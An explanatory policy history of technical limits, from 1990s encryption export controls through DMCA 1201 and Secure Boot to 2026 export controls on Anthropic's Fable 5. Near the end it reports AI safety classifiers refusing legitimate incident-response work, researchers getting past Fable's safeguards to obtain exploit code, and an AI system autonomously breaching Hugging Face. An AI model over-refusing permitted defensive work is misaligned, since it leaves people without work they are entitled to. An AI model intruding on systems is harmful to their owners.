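By then the administration had given up on a government chip and was promoting "key recovery". Under the version it announced in July 1996, private companies that the government trusted would hold the spare keys, and the software could use any algorithm. In October, Vice President Al Gore announced that firms could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. They had to show progress every six months or risk losing their licences, and after two years the limit for products without key recovery would fall back to 40 bits.

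The government's push for key recovery worked at first. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and RSA, formed an alliance to develop it, and the alliance grew to more than fifty members. The advocacy coalition framework would predict this of groups with material interests. However, it isn't clear how many of the companies meant to deliver key recovery. Bidzos, the president of RSA, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that it would be like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

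The civil-liberties groups and cryptographers did not follow the companies. In May 1997 the Center for Democracy and Technology published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, by eleven specialists including Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and Schneier. The paper left civil liberties aside and examined whether the system would work. The government wanted access to messages within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. To provide it, somebody would have to store, protect and quickly hand over an enormous number of keys, for thousands of products and police forces in many countries. Attackers would have reason to break into every store and bribe any employee with access. The paper also undermined the claim that customers would want the service anyway. A business may need a spare key for its stored files, but if a key for a phone call or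 a message in transit fails, the two parties can start again with a new one.

The Center had industry money, and it published the most damaging technical criticism seven months after much of the industry had accepted the government's offer. This is some evidence against the idea that companies had bought the opinions of the groups they funded. It isn't conclusive, because many firms had not joined the alliance and may have welcomed the criticism.

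Key recovery also needed other countries' cooperation, since a French bank was unlikely to buy software that American officials could open. France supported the American proposal in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it, and the organisation's 1997 guidelines did not endorse it. That October, the European Commission rejected the idea. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery requirement and allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to almost every country after a single review.

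That concession was already out of date. The government had long maintained that cracking DES would be extremely difficult and expensive, but two months earlier EFF, a non-profit group, had shown a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build and found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. Its more than 1,800 custom chips tried about 90 billion keys a second, so trying every key would take about nine days. Customers were asking for 128-bit encryption, which cost them no more than 56-bit.

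### Whether code is speech

Several programmers challenged the export rules in court as a "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The First Amendment to the US Constitution almost always forbids such requirements. Their argument required source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to count as speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function, which anyone could export, into an encryption system, which nobody could export without a licence. EFF sponsored his lawsuit in 1995. The judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and then held the licensing rules unconstitutional. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The judge struck down the new rules too, but the government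 obtained a stay that kept them in force during its appeal.

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a device for making computers work. Internet Library reports that one of the two judges in the majority found merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

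The opinion lasted less than five months. On September 30, two weeks after the White House promised to relax the rules, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rules then changed, the rehearing never took place, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. By then the Commerce Department had told Bernstein he could post his code.

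Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. He lost in 1998, when the trial judge called source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the court accepted that national security might outweigh the right in some cases and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new regulations. Karn lost his case in 1996, and it was still before the courts when the rules changed.

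No appeals court decision against the export rules survived. The only appellate ruling that remained in force, in Junger's case, came three months after the government had relaxed the rules. EFF now says that its 1990s cases helped to establish that "code is speech", and cites them against the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. The cases did help to establish that principle, but the courts never finally decided how much it forbids.

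### January 2000

Congress was also considering Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most export limits and banned mandatory key escrow. By 1999 it had 258 co-sponsors in the House, a majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto. Five committees had approved versions of it, although two of those versions kept strict controls.

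On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that key length would no longer decide whether a company could export an encryption product. The new regulations took effect on January 14, 2000. After a government review, companies could sell encryption products of any strength to private customers everywhere except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Developers could post open-source encryption software online after notifying the government. Later that year the European Union abolished most of its controls among friendly countries, and the United States did the same.

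Some controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists review before sale, reporting after sale, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces. Diffie and Landau note that products for large communication networks, the main target of American eavesdropping, did not qualify for the looser treatment. They consider the rules a clever compromise between business and the intelligence agencies.

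The export limits weakened security even after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the weak keys used in 1990s export versions, then crack those keys within hours. The weak option had remained in the software, mostly unnoticed, for fifteen years after there was any reason to include it.

The NSA also kept looking for access. Documents that its former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. The *New York Times* reported on memos suggesting that the agency had planted one in a standard random-number generator. RSA, Bidzos's old company, had made that generator the default in its software toolkit. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in secret methods because it had lost the public argument. The effort seems to have begun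 around 2000, which is consistent with that explanation, but nobody has documented the link.

### Which pressure did most

Historians mostly agree about these events but disagree about their causes. Kehl and colleagues credit years of joint campaigning by companies, experts and privacy groups. They had a reason to emphasise campaigning, because they were writing for New America, a think tank, to discourage a new round of the same dispute. Earlier, Pednekar-Magal and Shields (2003) stressed the conflict between the White House and Congress.

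Jarvis and Martin conclude that the fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. McConnell told them that privacy arguments were made too, but that officials could hear industry's arguments more easily. He also said that the court cases never came up as material in the policy papers that went to the President. Only one of the eleven interviewees, Richard George of the NSA, disagreed about industry's role, and he thought the court rulings had mattered most. The study is limited because the interviews took place more than twenty years later, four out of five people approached did not take part, and the eleven include no senator and no staff from the FBI or Microsoft, although one had advised the FBI.

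Part of the disagreement comes from treating several defeats as one. The Clipper chip was voluntary, so the lack of interest from manufacturers and customers is enough to explain its failure. Jarvis and Martin are persuasive about the collapse of key recovery in 1997 and 1998, because the foreign refusals gave officials direct evidence for the companies' forecast of lost sales. But they interviewed people about key escrow and didn't ask why the government gave up the export limits in 1999, when a House majority had signed up to SAFE and an appeals court had just ruled against the rules.

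Diffie and Landau explain that last step better. They list the growth of the Internet, open-source software that no single company controlled, the *Bernstein* case, and the Pentagon's wish to buy ordinary commercial products with good security. They also stress Europe. In December 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to put export controls on mass-market encryption above 64 bits, which some of them had not restricted before. Then reports about Echelon, an eavesdropping network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, convinced many Europeans that American agencies were spying on their companies, and cooperation broke down. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* records that the participating countries dropped the 64-bit limit in December 2000. Changing the regulations itself also let the administration avoid a statute that would have limited its discretion, and Gore,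 who was running for president, wanted Silicon Valley's support.

The availability of foreign encryption can't have been enough on its own to end export controls, because foreign products already outnumbered American ones in 1993 and the controls lasted almost seven more years. The law that governed munitions didn't require officials to consider foreign availability. The Commerce Department's law did, but when President Clinton moved encryption to that department in 1996, he exempted it from that requirement. The argument became stronger when companies could point to lost sales. Technical criticism also worked indirectly. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the 1997 paper stopped officials from saying that they knew what they were doing and should be trusted.

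Commercial interests probably did the most to defeat the restrictions, but they could also have ended the dispute on the government's terms. In late 1996 more than fifty companies were willing, at least on paper, to build key recovery in return for permission to export 56-bit encryption. If the Europeans had agreed to key recovery, many of these companies would have had little reason to object. The privacy groups and cryptographers would then have been on their own, and Baker doubts they could have won.

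Soon after the September 11 attacks in 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly gave up within weeks, even though a major security failure might be expected to increase support for restrictions.

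## When were limits built into computers accepted, and when were they refused?

Unlike the Clipper chip, some limits built into computers met little resistance. Six limits form three rough pairs. The two in each pair had a similar purpose or worked in a similar way, but people reacted to them differently, which gives some idea of what the opposition depended on. A limit counts as "accepted" here if it took effect and lasted, even if some people complained.

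### Two copyright laws with different targets

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, makes it illegal to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work or to supply tools for doing so. A first offence, if wilful and for profit, can bring up to five years in prison. The American court that ruled against DeCSS, the program for unlocking DVDs, applied this law.

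Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking copy-protection locks and publishing tools for doing so, but it puts almost no duty on computer makers. Congress added a clause saying that makers of electronics, telecommunications and computing products need not design them to respond to any particular copy-protection measure. The exception was analogue video recorders, which had to recognise a common anti-copying signal.

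Opponents of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act included libraries, universities, cryptographers, electronics makers, and telephone and Internet companies. Congress made concessions to most of them. Electronics makers got the clause on product design. Telephone and Internet companies got a separate part of the Act that limits their liability when customers copy illegally. Libraries and universities got a review every three years, in which the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. The Senate passed its version 99 to 0 in May 1998.

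The exemptions to section 1201 have grown from two in 2000 to a long list that covers some security research and the repair of cars and tractors. Each lasts three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews it. None allows the sale of tools, so a farmer may break the lock on her own tractor, but nobody may lawfully sell her a program to do it. When the Librarian declined in 2012 to renew an exemption for moving newly bought phones to another carrier, more than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that section 1201 restricts too much speech, and the law remains in force after a quarter of a century of complaints.

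In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings proposed requiring the manufacturers that section 1201 had spared to build in copy protection. The entertainment industry had encouraged him, according to College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline*. His *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (U.S. Senate, 2002), or CBDTPA, would have given device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners a year to agree on a copy-protection standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would write one. After that, selling a digital media device without the standard protection, or knowingly removing it, would carry the DMCA's penalties. The bill exempted devices that consumers already owned and kept the right to record television at home.

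Hollings defined a digital media device as "any hardware or software" that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, displays or plays them, or retrieves and passes them on. Nearly all text, pictures and software are copyrighted, so his definition covered email programs, every operating system's copy command and any music player that a volunteer gave away. He also wanted the standard's software to use open-source code, which anyone can read and change, although changing it on a device would have been illegal. The law professor Pamela Samuelson warned in a slide in USENIX's *S. 2048* that the bill would probably outlaw open-source players and general-purpose computers.

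Senator Hollings thought the requirement Congress put on television sets in 1962 was a precedent, and he opened a hearing in February 2002 by recalling it, as the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2002) records. But the 1962 law made manufacturers include tuners for more channels, which added to what viewers could watch, and a television set couldn't run software written by others.

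The computer industry's trade associations opposed the bill at once. CCIA (2002), which represents computer and communications companies, predicted that it would produce unworkable standards and freeze innovation without affecting illegal copying. EFF blamed a "cartel of Hollywood plutocrats" in *Security Systems Standards and Certification Act (SSSCA)*, a campaign page named after an earlier draft. The bill never left committee. In January 2003 the record companies' association agreed with two computer-industry groups to oppose government technology mandates, which left the film studios more isolated.

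The CBDTPA is weaker evidence for the coalition theory than people usually assume. Users had sincere and well-founded objections, but the computer industry was much larger than the film industry, had strong reasons to fight the bill, and would probably have stopped it without the users' help.

### A flag for television and a mark on money

In late 2003, a government agency and a group of central banks each arranged for ordinary equipment to block certain uses when it detected a hidden signal. The agency lost in court, but the banks' system is still in use.

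American television stations had begun to broadcast digital programmes without encryption, and the studios feared viewers would post perfect copies online. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) required that, from July 2005, every new device able to receive these broadcasts check for a "broadcast flag", a few bits in the signal. A device that found the flag could send the programme only through outputs with approved protection. Viewers could still record programmes, and old equipment would keep working.

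The broadcast flag put little burden on television makers, because they could reuse protection they already built in for pay channels. Zenith told the FCC it expected the cost to be "very small". The heads of the cable, broadcasting and consumer-electronics lobbies all praised the FCC's order, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves Broadcast Flag*. Philips had objected to an early version that would have favoured copy protection designed by its rivals. Computer makers had more to lose, because a tuner card inside a PC would have had to shrink high-definition pictures to 350,000 pixels, about the resolution of a DVD.

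Thousands of people wrote to the FCC against the broadcast flag. Libraries worried about its effect on teaching and archives, and the American Foundation for the Blind worried about its effect on people who modify equipment so that blind viewers can use it. Other critics said the flag wouldn't work because anyone could record from an older set or an analogue output. One commenter calculated that uploading an hour of high-definition television could take four days. The FCC admitted that the threat wasn't imminent and that some people would get round the flag. It argued that a "speed bump" was enough, and pointed out that studios had earned a record $11.6 billion from DVDs in a year when anyone could download the program that unlocked them.

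Nine groups sued over the broadcast flag. Public Knowledge, one of the nine, lists five library associations and four consumer and digital-rights organisations. For the court to hear the case, they had to show that the flag would probably harm at least one of their members. Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, supplied the example. Her library helped a professor put short clips from a Univision talk show online for a Spanish course, which the flag would probably have prevented.

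In May 2005, the judges in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (FindLaw) unanimously struck down the broadcast flag rule, solely because Congress had given the FCC power over equipment only while it receives a broadcast, and the flag took effect afterwards. The opinion barely discusses copying, and the judges didn't decide whether the flag conflicted with copyright law or whether the FCC had reasoned badly.

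Congress could have given the FCC the power it lacked. Philips had already sent the FCC a list of device laws Congress had passed, including the 1962 tuner law, a 1990 law on caption decoders for deaf viewers, and a 1996 law on the V-chip, which lets parents block violent programmes. After the ruling, the broadcasters promised to ask Congress for a law like these, according to TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that rarely agrees with consumer groups, urged Congress in *Broadcast Flag Burning* to refuse. Congress never passed a flag law, and the FCC (2011) eventually deleted the rules the court had struck down. The coalition had failed to persuade the FCC, but it won in court because one of its arguments was about jurisdiction.

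Adobe released a new version of its image editor Photoshop a few weeks before the FCC adopted the flag. Around the turn of the year, users found that it would not open good scans of some banknotes. A group of 27 central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, had developed the detection software and given it to Adobe without revealing how it worked. Colour copiers had contained similar detection for years. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a Cambridge computer scientist, noticed that his copier rejected banknotes because of a pattern of five small rings that many countries print on their money.

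Adobe built a check into Photoshop that blocked images of banknotes, but didn't tell customers about it or let them turn it off. The check also blocked lawful work, because American law allows colour pictures of banknotes if they are one-sided and much larger or smaller than the real thing. Some users complained of censorship in online forums, but no campaign followed, and Photoshop still has the check.

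Central banks had a technical advantage over the studios because they design the notes and can print marks that software easily recognises. Stopping casual users also achieves more against forgery than against file-sharing, because each forger has to make his own notes.

The people who lost lawful uses were few and unorganised, and they could switch to another program, such as GIMP, a free, volunteer-written image editor that doesn't check for banknotes. European officials were considering a proposal to require banknote detection in all image software. It would have covered GIMP and been a much better test of the coalition theory, but no such law followed.

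### Routers and Secure Boot

The next two limits concern firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a device. A Wi-Fi router is a small computer with a radio, and many owners replace its firmware with free alternatives such as DD-WRT, often because the maker has stopped fixing security holes. Replacing the firmware also lets an owner raise the radio's power or tune it to forbidden frequencies, including some used by airport weather radar.

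In 2014 the FCC adopted rules requiring makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment to prevent others from reprogramming it to operate outside its certified radio settings. In March 2015 it issued guidance asking makers to explain how a device was protected from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". At about the same time, the FCC was proposing wider rules for radio equipment. Developers naturally read the guidance as a plan to ban their software.

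Free-software groups organised a campaign, LibrePlanet's *Save WiFi* (2015). Open Source Initiative's *OSI Joins Comment to FCC on ET Docket No. 15-170* (2015) lists the signers of a joint comment, among them the projects behind OpenWrt and DD-WRT. EFF collected more than 1,000 individual comments, and iFixit, which sells parts and tools for repairs, took the same side. Campaigners also used the safety argument themselves, saying that outsiders should be able to inspect firmware because Volkswagen had just admitted to hiding software in its cars that cheated emissions tests.

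The FCC changed the wording in November 2015 in response to objections. Julius Knapp, the head of its engineering office, wrote in a post reproduced in *FCC update re* (Ronan, 2015) that the agency had never meant to ban open-source firmware. He added that most comments supported the proposed rules and that the objections focused on this issue. The new guidance dropped the reference to DD-WRT and covered only changes that would put the radio outside its legal limits.

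By then some manufacturers had already found an easier way to comply. TP-Link (2016) confirmed that its changes for the new rules had made it impossible to install any third-party firmware. A maker has to pay for the engineering work of separating the radio settings from everything else, whereas a complete lock costs it little and burdens a minority of customers. Linksys chose to work with the third-party developers instead.

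The FCC addressed TP-Link's firmware lock in a settlement over a different violation. TP-Link had sold American customers routers with a setting that let them exceed American power limits. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that countries allow different Wi-Fi frequencies and power levels, and that making a separate model for each would be very difficult for manufacturers. In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and, according to Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*, to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware.

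The radio stayed locked, and TP-Link said developers must show that their firmware can't access the frequency or power settings. EFF welcomed the settlement but regretted that no owner could fully control such a router. This is close to what the bad-drafting explanation predicts, because a narrower rule kept the protection against interference and satisfied most of the objectors, though not those who wanted every part of the router open.

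Secure Boot went through a similar revision without government involvement. With Secure Boot, a PC's firmware checks the digital signature on the first software it loads, which stops malicious code from taking control before the operating system runs. In September 2011 Microsoft announced that new PCs certified for Windows 8 must have the check switched on. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer at Red Hat, pointed out that a PC holding only the keys of Microsoft and the manufacturer would refuse to start Linux. The Free Software Foundation gathered tens of thousands of signatures against what it called "restricted boot".

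Microsoft's final certification rules required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off or install their own keys. Linux distributors also arranged for Microsoft to sign a small program that starts their systems, so most users never needed to turn it off. A Spanish Linux association complained to the European Commission in 2013, but the complaint had little effect. Opposition faded and didn't return in force when Microsoft let manufacturers drop the off switch in 2015. Most manufacturers kept the switch, although some online games now won't run with Secure Boot off.

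On tablets with ARM processors, Microsoft instead forbade manufacturers to offer a switch, and the campaign didn't change that. Few people bought the tablets, and those who did seem to have minded the lock less than the shortage of apps, much as TiVo's owners hadn't minded the lock on their devices.

### The six limits compared

| Limit | Control point | Who paid | Could the owner opt out? | Who organised against it | Outcome |
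|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBDTPA (2002) | Sellers of nearly all digital hardware and software | Computer and electronics makers, software authors | No | Computer industry, EFF | Died in committee |
| Broadcast flag (2003) | Sellers of digital television receivers and tuner cards | Makers, slightly; libraries, teachers and hobbyists | No, except by keeping old equipment | Libraries, consumer and digital-rights groups | Struck down in 2005 |
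| Router rules (2015) | Router makers, through firmware | Makers; people who replace firmware | Not for the radio | Firmware developers, users, a repair company | Narrowed; TP-Link agreed to reopen its routers |
| DMCA section 1201 (1998) | People who break locks or publish tools | Researchers, repairers, libraries | Only under an exemption, reviewed every three years | Libraries, cryptographers, electronics makers | Passed; still in force |
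| Banknote detection (public in 2004) | Publishers of image software, copier makers | Publishers, slightly; people with lawful uses | No, but other programs lack it | Nobody, beyond forum complaints | Still in use |
| Secure Boot (2011) | PC firmware | PC makers, Linux distributors | Usually | Linux developers, Free Software Foundation | Adopted, with an off switch on PCs |

Limits built into computers do not always provoke coalitions; banknote detection did not. Organised opponents of Section 1201 and Secure Boot won concessions but failed to remove either limit. The broadcast flag was defeated, but most of the affected industry had supported it, so it is poor evidence that these rules unite companies with their users.

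The option to turn a limit off doesn't explain which limits people accepted. It helps to explain why Linux users tolerated Secure Boot, but Photoshop users tolerated its block on banknote images without that option. Government involvement alone doesn't explain the objections either. Television viewers accepted the tuner, caption and V-chip rules, which are federal law just as Section 1201 is, though those rules added functions to their sets, and parents can leave the V-chip off. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, also passed after Congress exempted online services.

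Under the accepted limits, most people who lost something useful could get it back through an exemption, a setting or another product. The CBDTPA would have left them no such alternative, because the bill covered every program and device that handled digital works. Six cases are too few to establish that this explains why some limits were accepted, however, and other differences between the cases fit the outcomes nearly as well. In particular, the cheap limits tended to survive, and the one that would have cost the computer industry most never got a vote.

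Broadcasters have since pursued the flag's purpose in a way that needs no device mandate. Many stations that have adopted ATSC 3.0, a newer broadcasting standard, encrypt their free channels, and a private body certifies the devices that may decrypt them. Section 1201 can then protect the encryption. The FCC had rejected encryption in 2003 because it would make existing equipment useless.

Opponents of encrypting ATSC 3.0 broadcasts have sent the FCC thousands of filings, according to TV Technology's *Securing the Future of Broadcast TV in the U.S*, and Public Knowledge calls the system a privatisation of a public medium. Silicondust, which makes television tuners, asked stations to drop the encryption during a national test of emergency alerts in 2026. Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026) reports that three services agreed. Lerman Senter's *FCC Seeks Comments on ATSC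 3.0 Transition Issues* explains that the FCC has asked whether it should regulate the encryption. By early December 2026 the FCC had set no final rules, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency wasn't "all in" on the new standard.

Tayloe and Daneman (2026) report in *Carr* that broadcasters want a firm date for switching off the old signal. Until the FCC sets one, viewers whose equipment can't decrypt the new broadcasts can keep watching the old ones.

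## Why do security experts oppose rules meant to improve security?

A company that wants to know whether its network is safe often pays someone to break into it. The tester finds a flaw and writes a short program, called a proof of concept, to show that an intruder could exploit it. Engineers repair the flaw and rerun the program to check the repair. A criminal could turn the same program into a real attack. A rule that limits hacking tools therefore also limits the people who defend computers. Defenders led the opposition to two American export controls, one the Commerce Department drafted in 2015 and one it imposed in June 2026.

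### How a rule against spyware caught bug reports

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that had agreed to control mass-market encryption in 1998, added "intrusion software" to its control list. European companies had been selling governments such software, which secretly took over phones and laptops, and some governments used it against dissidents. Zetter (2015) reported in *Wired* that officials wanted to stop these sales to repressive regimes.

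The member countries defined intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections, and then to take or alter data or make a program carry out instructions from outside. They placed export controls on products for creating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and on the know-how for developing it, but not on the software itself, because anyone who travelled with an infected laptop would then have been exporting it.

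The definition describes how spyware works, but a proof of concept often works the same way. Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the manufacturer in private and publish the details once a fix is ready. If the manufacturer is in another country, that private report could count as an export of controlled know-how. The Wassenaar countries hadn't intended to control anything available to the public, according to Techdirt's *US Government Making Another Attempt To Regulate Code*, but a flaw reported only in private isn't public yet.

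The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published the American draft on May 20, 2015, as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It proposed to require a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and to normally refuse one for products that contained or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about. American law also treats giving controlled know-how to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so an engineer in California might have needed a licence to discuss a bug with a foreign colleague in the same office.

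Google (2015) warned that the proposed export controls could leave billions of people "persistently less secure" and expected to need thousands of licences, according to iTnews' *Google joins chorus against infosec export controls proposal*. EFF wanted governments to watch spyware sales but called the draft vague and overbroad, as Mureșan reported for the security company Bitdefender. That September, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo phone-hacking contest that paid researchers for new flaws, because it couldn't be sure of getting licences in time.

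The bureau received almost 300 comments and never put the draft into force. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries to renegotiate, and took security specialists with it, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In December 2017, after years of talks, the members exempted know-how that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the part about communicating with intrusion software, so that defenders could take over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, without a licence. *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) described the change for the security industry.

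The Commerce Department published a new rule in October 2021, effective March 2022, that lets companies send these products to most customers without a licence. Companies still need a licence to sell to many governments that the United States distrusts, or if they know that someone will use the product on a computer without its owner's permission.

This case is the clearest support so far for the idea that such coalitions form because of bad drafting. Most of the opponents accepted a control on spyware once it exempted their own work, and the rule still covered its main target. It is less certain that the control did much against spyware. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence and revoked it in 2016 only after hackers published the company's customer list.

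### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers use them.

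Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on June 11. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to deal with the problem or withdraw the models (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived that afternoon.

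Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials were also worried about who would get Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode had damaged officials' trust. The National Security Agency was reportedly asking for export controls before Fable came out.

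The order covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't have sorted its customers just by asking their nationality. Many people reach its models through other companies' products, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, and Anthropic can't see who is typing. The worldwide shutdown that evening may have been intended. A US official told Axios that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

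Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the government's evidence narrow. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set by Congress in law. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model.

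### The security leaders' letter and what it obtained

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), more than 40 people had signed by the evening of June 14, including security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Two days later, nearly 150 had signed. The signatories wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and that several other models could do what had alarmed the White House.

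Moussouris read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave her a copy. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she described what the researchers had obtained as ordinary defensive work. Engineers need to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she thought Anthropic couldn't remove Fable's ability to help with this without making the model worse at defence. She compared the order with the 2013 wording she had helped to renegotiate. In both cases, officials named a narrow danger and then restricted a much larger group of people.

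On June 13, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) launched an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. It cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Customers who had just lost Fable could now download a model that nobody could switch off. The order didn't create this competitor, since the company must have built GLM-5.2 long before.

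On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls.

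Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Government testers had found Anthropic's earlier fixes inadequate, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding. So the signers of the letter got Fable back with less of the ability they had defended. On July 2 Moussouris published a post titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

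No account of the negotiations lists the security leaders' letter among the reasons the controls ended. Anthropic's engineers spent more than two weeks persuading officials that the safeguards worked, and the company promised the government earlier access to its future models. The letter may have made it easier for officials to settle, but they could plausibly have reached the same settlement without it.

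### How far the 1990s comparison goes

EFF opposed the order as a repeat of the 1990s encryption controls. It accepts that the real risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation, but it objected that the government had restricted one company's models while other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary testing scheme.

The two disputes are very similar politically. In both, officials relied on evidence they wouldn't publish, and companies warned that customers would turn to foreign products. The legal similarity is weaker because Daniel Bernstein, the Berkeley student who sued over encryption, wanted to publish source code, whereas Fable customers receive only answers to their questions from Anthropic's model, not the model's code.

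That difference may hurt the government more than its critics. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule applies to the "release" of technology, and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The order also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few named countries, though the order covered foreigners from every country. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

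EFF also does not address a practical difference between encryption and a model that can find and exploit flaws without help. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and its main drawback for others is that the police may not be able to read a criminal's messages. Such a model can directly harm strangers.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an intruder got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the site where people share AI models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an AI system that took thousands of separate actions over a weekend. Staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what it had done.

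Hugging Face first sent the records to commercial models, which were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the records because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the records inside the company.

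The filter that Anthropic had tightened two weeks earlier to satisfy the government may have contributed to Fable blocking the work. But Opus blocked it too, and security workers had been joking about Fable's oversensitive safeguards since launch day.

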